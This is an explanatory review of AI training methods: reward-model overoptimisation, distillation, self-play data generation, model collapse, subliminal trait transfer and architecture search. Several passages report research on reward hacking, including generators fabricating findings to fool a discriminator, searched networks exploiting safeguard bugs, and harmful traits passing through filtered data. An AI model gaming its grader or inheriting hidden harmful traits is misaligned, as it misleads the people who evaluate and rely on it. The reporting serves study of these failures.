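They also tried a task that no program can check, writing the abstract of a US medical research grant from its title alone. Biomedical experts who saw a real abstract next to one from the trained generator mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 21–37% when the fake came from leading commercial models. Five language models acting as judges were fooled less often, 35% of the time. With only a title to work from, the generator learned to make up preliminary findings, because the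 discriminator rewards resemblance to real abstracts, which cite such findings.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The main objection to all of these methods is that a judge's score is only a stand-in for quality. If training pushes the score high enough, quality may stop rising and then fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the team used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

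One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gains in gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. (This β is unrelated to the penalty above.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

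Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The drift penalty did not help because it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the training sooner would have done.

Systematic errors explain the fall in quality, since random errors alone would not cause it. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal spread, then quality rises on average by half as much as the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias while quality stays flat or falls.

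Current graders have the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate set of medical questions. Its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the grader used in training kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the individual criteria that the grader had newly marked as met during a model's training. With GPT-4o-mini grading medical questions, all three frontier models rejected 39% of these new passes early in training and 65% by the end. The grader often passed an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, for instance, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

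A generator can learn to exploit its critic even when the critic keeps learning too. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) trained a model of financial markets against such a critic. All three runs improved on the starting model by 16–22% within about 20 steps. The generator then began to exploit the critic, and by step 50 two runs had lost their gains and the third was 25% worse than the starting model.

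### Fresh labels, more judges and verifiers

One reply is to keep collecting labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the cycle: raters compare the newest policy's answers, engineers retrain the reward model, and the policy trains again. The difficulty is how much each label buys. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

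√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Their experiments fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. If the gain were simply proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

That result covers comparisons chosen in advance. Labels on the policy's latest answers could be more useful, because they would expose the errors it is currently exploiting, but Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work. Training also has to wait for people to provide such labels. A discriminator gets them without further human work, which is its main advantage over a reward model, provided somebody has already collected good reference answers.

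Another approach is to use several judges, on the theory that an answer is less likely to fool all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this to reward models. It works less well when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

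A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric either. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the stronger grader, then had the three frontier models compare its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts with the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% checked truth or penalised faults.

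Yang and colleagues made the target harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score on science questions was as high as 57.4% with this change, compared with 50.4% without it. The score in the better run still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

Engineers can also stop training at the peak, if they can find it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal of it in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. The gap closely tracked the frontier panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's, while the training grader's score was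 still rising at the end of training.

Verifiers are the strongest remedy where they exist. A program that checks an answer by multiplying two numbers doesn't favour long answers. But a verifier checks only what its rule covers, so an answer can pass and still be badly written. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifier with a discriminator. An answer earns nothing unless it passes the verifier, so the discriminator can't reward a wrong one. The discriminator is trained only on passing answers and rewards those that resemble human work. No such verifier exists for grant abstracts, medical advice or poems.

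## Training a network on data another network makes

A teacher network can supply the answers another network trains on, and sometimes the questions too, whereas a judge can only score answers the network already gives. How much this helps AI progress depends on whether the teacher's output contains anything the best existing networks lack. For instance, a small network can be trained to copy a large one with little compute, but there is no better network for the best one to copy.

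### Copying a teacher's probabilities

Distillation takes its name from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). An ordinary label for a photograph gives only the right answer, while a trained network also gives some probability to every wrong answer. In the paper's example, a network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A student network trained on these probabilities, called soft targets, learns that cars look more like trucks than like carrots.

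A good network is often so confident that the wrong answers barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities with a temperature, T. If the teacher's last layer gives class i the number z_i, the probability of that class is

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

Suppose the teacher's numbers are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot:

| Target for the student | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
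|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 |
| Teacher, T = 20 | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.258 |

The gradient for each of the student's own numbers is (student's probability − target)/T. If the student starts by giving each class a third, training on the ordinary label pushes "garbage truck" and "carrot" down equally hard. Training on the teacher's probabilities at T = 1 does almost the same, with gradients of 0.331 for "garbage truck" and 0.333 for "carrot". At T = 4 the gradients are 0.041 and 0.068, so training pushes "carrot" down 1.7 times as hard as "garbage truck". The student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training and T = 1 afterwards.

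Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 errors when it trained on labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they raised the one weight that sets how readily it answers "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits.

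In a speech-recognition test, the teacher was the average of ten networks. One such network, trained on labels, classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, and the average of all ten classified 61.1%. A single network of the same size, distilled from that average, reached 60.8% and took a tenth as much computation to run as the ten. It did better than an identical network trained on the same recordings because its teacher had used ten times as much computation.

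Distillation therefore helps a capability spread faster. A company can serve a cheaper copy to more people, or run more copies as research agents on the same chips. Distillation alone does not improve the best models, because a frontier model has no stronger model to learn from, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Absolute Zero*. Something else has to improve the teacher first, such as averaging ten networks or, in Go, searching ahead.

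### Data designed for fast learning

The teacher in distillation usually labels existing examples. Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, trained a network to invent the examples. They worked at Uber, and the team included Jeff Clune, who had proposed AI-generating algorithms earlier that year. Unlike the two networks in a GAN, their generator and learner cooperate:

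1. The generator turns random noise and a label into an artificial example, such as a picture of a 7.
2. A new network with random weights, the learner, trains on a few batches of these examples. For handwritten digits it took 32 steps.
3. The program tests the learner on real data and computes its loss.
4. The gradient of that loss runs back through all of the learner's training steps to the generator's weights, which move in the direction that would have made the learner better.

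The best examples for this purpose need not be realistic. In the earlier one-weight network, w started at 1 and should have reached 3, but one step on the real example (input 2, answer 6) took it only to 1.8. A false example with input 2 and answer 12 takes it all the way in one step:

1 − 0.05 × 2 × 2 × (2 − 12) = 3.

For a network that starts at w = 2, the same example pushes the weight too far, to 3.6. To keep the generator from fitting its examples to one starting point, Such and colleagues used a new learner with random weights in every round. The resulting digits looked odd and the artificial CIFAR-10 photographs were unrecognisable, but in the first few steps networks learned faster from them than from real pictures.

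The aim was to speed up neural architecture search, which has to train many candidate networks to find the best. Among the more promising half of the candidates, the ranking after a short training run on artificial data had a correlation of 0.56 with the ranking after 100 passes through real data. Three passes through real data gave a correlation of 0.52 and took about nine times as long per candidate, which is the speed-up the paper reports. Across all candidates, the correlation for artificial data was only 0.36.

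In a full search, Such and colleagues used artificial data to compare 800 random designs in 0.67 days on one graphics chip, against 10 days with real data. The best designs had almost the same error, 3.84% with artificial data and 3.88% with real data. Another shortcut, in which candidates share weights, took 0.25 days and reached 3.92%, so artificial data was competitive but not the fastest method.

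Sending gradients back through a whole training run takes a lot of computation. When Such and colleagues found it too slow for the architectures they were searching, they trained the generator on smaller networks instead. They also suggested a teacher that would adjust its examples to the learner's progress. Language-model systems now do this, but they train the teacher with rewards instead of sending gradients back through the learner's training.

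### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, learned without any human games. For each position, its network produces a probability p for every move and a value v, which estimates who will win. The network then guides a tree search through possible continuations. Each move's share of the search's visits gives a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does. The program plays against itself using π until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

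The network then trains to predict both the search and the result. *Chess AI*, an article on chess programs, gives the loss for AlphaZero, the later version that also plays chess:

L = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c|θ|².

The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is the distillation loss, with the search as the teacher. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search changes these to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The middle term starts at 1.09 and falls to its minimum of 0.75 when the network's probabilities match the search's. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

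The next search starts from better suggestions, so it spends more time on good moves and finds even better ones. DeepMind (2017) wrote that each round improves the program slightly and also raises the quality of the next round's games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the finished program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion by 100 games to 0.

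The rules of Go determine which moves are best, but working that out takes a great deal of computation. The search does some of that computation, and training stores the results in the network's weights. The rules also determine who wins every game, without error. Few tasks outside games and mathematics have a simulator that is so exact and takes so little computation to run.

### Models that set their own problems

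Absolute Zero replaces the rules of Go with a computer that runs Python code. One language model both sets and solves the problems. For example, it might write a program that doubles a number and adds 1, and choose 3 as the input. The computer runs the program and gets 7. The model can then practise three tasks: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives 7, or writing the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether each answer is right.

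The model also receives a reward for setting useful problems. The reward is zero if the model solves the problem on every attempt or on none, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the reward is 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, though the reward is highest for problems that the model can only just solve.

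They measured the average score on standard tests of coding and mathematics:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-weight model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. It scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger Qwen models kept improving.

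"Zero" refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the weakest of them gained the least. Training a model to set better problems also mattered less than training it to solve them. In a version based on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, the score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 when both skills were trained, and to 45.4 when only solving was.

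Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the verifier too. They start with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of the ten answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, eight earn 0.4 and ten earn nothing. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven answers agreed.

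A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights started with an average mathematics score of 42.6. Huang and colleagues also tried using one model in both roles, and had Google's Gemini check how often the majority answers were right:

| Round | Score, two copies | Majority answers correct | Score, one model | Majority answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
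| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. Voting can help at first. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts over many different wrong answers. The right answer will usually win the vote, and training will make it more common. On a harder question, one wrong answer might come up 50% of the time and the right one 30%. The wrong answer will then usually win, and training will make the right one rarer. As the challenger's questions get harder, more of them are like this.

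The decline must have some cause besides wrong majority answers. A model with 0.6 billion weights started to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its majority answers were correct, while the 4-billion-weight model improved until fewer than half of its majority answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it made itself also reduces variety and amplifies the model's existing biases.

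The self-made problems were still useful. Training the same model on a standard set of human-labelled problems instead gave better results on only six of ten tests. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human-labelled problems alone.

### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues' suspicion refers to a result in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). If each model trains on the previous model's output, the models first lose rare cases. Later, their output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. This is called model collapse, and it is different from mode collapse, which can happen within a single GAN.

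Random sampling alone can make models lose subjects when each one trains on text the previous one wrote. Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection are about beekeeping, and each model learns the proportions of its training texts perfectly, then writes 100 texts for the next model. The chance that none of the first model's texts is about beekeeping is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and once the subject is missing, no later model can bring it back. Other subjects can disappear the same way, so eventually only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for bell curves. If each curve is fitted to a sample drawn from the previous one, the spread eventually shrinks to zero.

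They also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the model got only slightly worse.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that throwing away old data causes the collapse. Its experiments confirmed that models degrade when each generation's output replaces the original data. Across a range of model sizes and designs, the collapse did not occur when the output was added to the real data and all earlier output. Accumulating data in this way is closer to what happens on the internet, where old human writing remains available.

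*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research showing that, even without collapsing, a model trained on such an accumulated mixture can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and suggests that long-term stability may require new real data in every generation.

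All of this concerns output that nobody has checked. Shumailov and colleagues warn against "indiscriminate" use of generated data. Filtering can make a large difference, even when the filter is crude. R-Zero keeps only questions on which three to seven answers agreed. Without that rule, its score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, barely above the untrained model's 26.3.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

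Filters remove only the faults they can detect. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to them. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything not in the required format, then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the sequences. Asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

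The Nature version of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that more worrying traits passed on in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the sequences it generated. The student still gave harmful answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The figure was 8% for students trained on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only solutions with correct answers and no visible sign of harmful intent.

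A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its score for owls is a, its output for number prompts is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, so its output for number prompts also becomes 1. A student that starts from the same weights and copies only the number outputs has the loss (a + b − 1)². The loss has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls without having trained on any question about animals. If the number outputs had not depended on a, it would have stayed at 0.

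Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a student that takes a small step towards copying the teacher's output, on any data, can't move away from the teacher and will almost always move closer. In their experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed traits to each other.

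*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper studies models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect less consistent in such models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. But LoRA is a less likely explanation for another of their experiments, in which a small image classifier learned to recognise digits by copying a teacher's meaningless extra outputs on random images.

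AI companies routinely train new models on the output of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit an unnoticed fault along with useful skills. Cloud and colleagues used tasks much simpler than real training, and they don't know which traits can pass on this way. Using a teacher with a different starting point from the student's would probably prevent most of the transfer, but a company's own previous model is often the best teacher it has.

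### When generated data adds something

Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of problems. If it trains on all its own answers, 70% of the training data are wrong and nothing pushes it to improve. A verifier that removes the wrong answers leaves only correct ones, and its decisions give the model information it did not have. A right-or-wrong decision carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 30% it carries 0.88 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. This is one reason to set problems near the limit of what a model can do.

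A verifier for code or arithmetic can't give a model facts that were missing from its original training data. *Dr. Zero* (2026) therefore has one copy of a model write questions that a second copy must answer with a search engine. As the second copy improves, the question-writer gets less reward for easy questions, so it moves on to questions that take several searches. This training needs no questions or answers written by people, but it depends on the documents that the search engine finds, many of which people wrote.

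Open-ended work is harder because there is often no verifier and no single answer to vote on. Huang and colleagues named creative writing and dialogue as tasks that R-Zero could not easily handle. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended text, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. A learned judge brings back the risk that the solver will exploit the judge's mistakes, as happens with reward models.

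## Automated search for network designs and training rules

In most of the methods described so far, people chose the structure of the networks and the rule for updating their weights. A program can search for both, and ten years of such searches provide evidence on the second dividing question, whether automated design beats human design when both use the same amount of computing. Searches have found slightly better image classifiers than people had designed, and the computing time for a search has fallen from thousands of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day) to about an hour on one chip. But people had usually chosen the set of possible designs so well that a design picked from it at random worked almost as well as the one the search found.

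### Space, strategy and scoring

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides methods for automated network design into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can choose from. The search strategy determines which design it tries next. Performance estimation scores each design, most simply by training the network and testing it on data held back from training.

Search spaces usually contain far too many networks to try them all. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) uses one in which a network has 12 layers, each layer applies one of six operations, and each of the 66 possible connections between layers can be present or absent. That makes 6¹² × 2⁶⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹ networks. Many researchers therefore search only for a small block of operations, called a cell, and build the network by stacking copies of it. The same paper's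 cell space has about 1.3 × 10¹¹ members, which is still too many to train.

### From 800 chips to one

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs a design one choice at a time, such as the height, width and number of a layer's filters. A program builds the network from this design, trains it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R is the accuracy cubed. The controller is then trained so that the choices it made become more or less probable in proportion to R − b, where b is a running average from earlier designs. If b is 0.75, a network with 92% accuracy gets 0.92³ − 0.75 = +0.029, so its choices become more probable, while one with 90% accuracy gets −0.021, so its choices become less probable.

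The reward doesn't show which choices helped, so the controller needs many examples. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 chips. Their best design misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs. DenseNet-BC, which people had designed, misclassified 3.46% and had fewer weights.

The earlier search had taken 28 days on 800 GPUs, or 22,400 GPU-days. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) cut this to 2,000 GPU-days by using faster chips and by searching for a cell, a small block of layers, instead of a whole network. They found the cell on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of it for the much larger ImageNet collection. The resulting network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. That was 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, and NASNet-A used 28% less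 computation per picture.

Evolution is a simpler strategy. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step, their program drew 25 at random, copied the design of the most accurate one, made a small random change to it and trained the result. It then added the new network to the population and removed the oldest, however accurate it was. Because a network's accuracy depends partly on luck, this rule keeps a design in the population only if its copies are also accurate after training.

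Real and colleagues ran five searches with each of three methods: evolution, reinforcement learning and random choice. Each search trained 20,000 networks and used 450 GPUs for about a week, or about 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution improved fastest at first, and its final networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning. Both methods beat random choice.

Nearly all of this computing time goes into training candidates whose weights are then thrown away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* introduced ENAS, which keeps the weights. It puts every possible operation and connection into one large network, so that each candidate design is a path through it. Two candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights, so the program can score a new candidate without training it from scratch. The search found a good cell in 0.45 days on one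 chip. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), points out that "one-shot" methods like this no longer separate the search strategy from the scoring.

### Searching by gradient descent

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) also removed the controller. Wherever the design has to include one of several operations, it computes all of them and mixes the results. Each operation has an adjustable number α, and its share of the mixture is e^α divided by the sum of e^α over all the operations. With three operations and every α at 0, each gets a third. If the α for convolution rises to 1, convolution gets 58% and the others 21% each. Gradient descent can adjust the α values just as it adjusts weights. At the end, the program keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains a new network containing only those.

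The method trains the weights on half of the training photographs and the α's on the other half. When Liu and colleagues instead trained both together on all the photographs, the error rose to 3.56%, worse than their random search.

The update to α must also allow for the way the weights will respond. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one weight w and one design number α:

L_train = (w − α)², L_val = αw − 2α + 1.

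Training brings w to the value of α, so the validation loss L_val becomes α² − 2α + 1 = (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. But if the program holds w fixed when it computes the slope of L_val with respect to α, it gets w − 2. Following that slope takes both α and w to 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0.

DARTS avoids this by first taking a trial training step of size ξ, which gives w′ = w − 2ξ(w − α). It then works out the slope at w′, including the effect of α on w′:

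slope = w′ − 2 + 2ξα.

With ξ = 0.5, the trial step gives w′ = α, and the slope is 2α − 2, which is zero at the correct answer, α = 1. On CIFAR-10, the trial step lowered the error from 3.00% to 2.76% but increased the computation from 1.5 to 4 GPU-days. Generative Teaching Networks apply the same idea to a learner's entire training run.

Three years later, *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) introduced TE-NAS, which scores candidates without training them at all. These are the published results for CIFAR-10:

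| Design | Year | Search strategy | GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | 2016 | People | Unknown | 3.46% |
| Zoph and Le's best | 2016 | Reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| Shake-Shake with cutout | 2017 | People | Unknown | 2.56% |
| NASNet-A | 2017 | Reinforcement learning, cells | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 2018 | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 2018 | Weight sharing | 0.45 | 2.89% |
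| DARTS | 2018 | Gradient descent | 4 | 2.76% |
| TE-NAS | 2021 | No training of candidates | 0.05 | 2.63% |

The computing time needed for a search fell by a factor of more than 400,000 in about five years, though faster chips account for some of this. Search contributed less to the fall in error than it seems to have, because the first two designs trained without cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training picture. Cutout alone lowered NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%. One clear advantage of the searched designs is their smaller size. NASNet-A has 3.3 million weights, compared with 26.2 million for the hand-designed Shake-Shake.

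The table doesn't show whether search outperforms human design given the same resources, because nobody recorded how many failed experiments preceded the human designs. The search figures are also incomplete. DARTS needed an additional GPU-day to choose among its four searches and another 1.5 GPU-days to train the final network. None of the figures includes the work of building the search space or tuning the search method.

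Search methods that need little compute can also fail on new data. *DARTS+* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of CIFAR-10's 10, DARTS produced a design full of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. Stopping the search early fixed this.

### Random search comes close

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that these methods had faced weak competition. The ENAS paper had compared its cell with a single random one, and the DARTS paper had used the best of 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and two of the usual shortcuts. One version stopped unpromising candidates early, which let it try more than 700 designs. The other shared weights as ENAS does, but picked its candidates at random:

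| Method, in the DARTS search space | GPU-days | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 4 | 3.29% |

The 2.85% was the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92%, so DARTS kept a small lead. On a language task, one run of random search did better than DARTS and another did worse. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

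Random search does well here because the search space contains hardly any bad designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, drew 214 random designs from the DARTS space and trained each one fully. The worst had an error of 3.82% and the best 2.44%, lower than any searched design in the table above (though choosing the best of 214 by test score understates its error). They then filled the space with operations they expected to work badly. The average error rose by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the low error came mostly from the arrangement of cells, which people had designed.

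Yang and colleagues also tested eight search methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the designs found by search did worse than the average random design from the same search space. On CIFAR-10, search improved accuracy by at most 0.69 points, while changing the training recipe, for example by adding cutout and training for longer, improved it by more than 3. Retraining a design with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, more than the gap between DARTS and random search with weight sharing.

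Zoph and colleagues had noticed part of this in 2017, when they reported that random search was only slightly worse than reinforcement learning in their cell space. They took this as a sign that the space was well built. They were right, but this also means that much of the credit for NASNet belongs to the people who built the space.

### Harder tasks and wider spaces

CIFAR-10 may have been too easy a test to tell search methods apart. *NASTransfer* (2020) confirms that the training recipe matters a lot on small image datasets, but finds that it matters little on ImageNet. With a simple recipe, the design from DARTS reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while the design from a rival method, NAO, reached 63.6%. A more elaborate recipe made both slightly worse and left them more than 7 points apart.

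Later benchmarks moved away from ordinary photographs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), which uses a language model to build the search space, also lists earlier results on ten varied tasks, including heart recordings, satellite data and fluid flow. Designs by field experts did better than a version of DARTS on seven of the ten. The DARTS version did better on the other three, by a wide margin on images projected onto a sphere, where its error was 48%, compared with 67% for the expert design.

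Seven further tasks came from a competition whose entrants could not see the data in advance. The best conventional search method for each task had an average error of 15.0%, compared with 26.2% for ResNet-18, a standard human design. This comparison favours search, because the best of six methods was chosen after the results were known and nobody had adapted ResNet-18 to these tasks. Still, search seems most useful on problems that no expert has spent years on. It is less useful on the problems AI companies care about most, which experts have already worked on extensively.

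A more basic complaint is that search has never found anything like the transformer. *einspace* (2024) calls the results of architecture search "fairly prosaic" and attributes this largely to narrow search spaces. DARTS, for example, chooses among convolutions and similar operations, so it could not have found a transformer.

Some researchers have therefore replaced the list of ready-made parts with a grammar, a set of rules for combining simpler operations. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) describes a grammar that can express every earlier search space its team knew of. *Towards Discovering Neural Architectures from Scratch* describes search spaces hundreds of orders of magnitude larger than those commonly used. Einspace builds networks from operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and simple non-linear functions,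 and can express both convolutional networks and transformers.

*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, November 2026) extended einspace to models that predict the next piece of a text. The main difficulty was preventing a network from using the text it was supposed to predict. A transformer's designers block this by hand, but a program that combines operations freely can let later words leak back in many ways. While the researchers were still building their safeguards, the evolutionary search kept producing networks that exploited bugs in them, because any network with access to the next word scored extremely well.

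With the leaks closed, each search tried 1,000 designs. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better:

| Text | GPT-2 design | Mamba design | Search from scratch | Search starting from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays, letter by letter | 6.14 | 5.89 | 6.11 | 5.66 |
| Simple children's stories | 9.00 | 9.95 | 18.36 | 9.12 |

The search matched GPT-2 on Shakespeare, which is impressive because it began with no network at all. But it did far worse than either human design on the children's stories, which needed larger models and longer training. Starting the search from GPT-2 didn't improve on that design either. Woehrle and colleagues blame a crude search method and hope that a better one, with more compute, will do well. A wider space contains more good designs, but they make up a much smaller share of it, so finding one takes more compute.

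All the networks the search found pass information between words through some variant of attention, the transformer's central operation. People had already narrowed the choice, since the grammar offered only attention and convolution for this purpose, so the search did not rediscover the transformer's main idea entirely on its own.

### Search in language models

Most searches for language-model designs have rearranged known blocks, such as attention, convolution and recurrence. Since late 2024, the chip company Nvidia has used this approach on large models that others had already trained, to make them cheaper to run.

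Nvidia's *Puzzle* (2024) takes a finished model and trains several replacements for each layer that need less compute but reproduce the original layer's output, a form of distillation. Engineers measure how much time each replacement saves and how much quality it loses. An optimisation program then picks one version of each layer so that the whole model meets its speed and memory limits. A model with 80 layers and two versions of each has about 10²⁴ combinations, but scoring the layers separately takes only 160 measurements. Scoring them separately depends on the quality losses from different layers roughly adding up.

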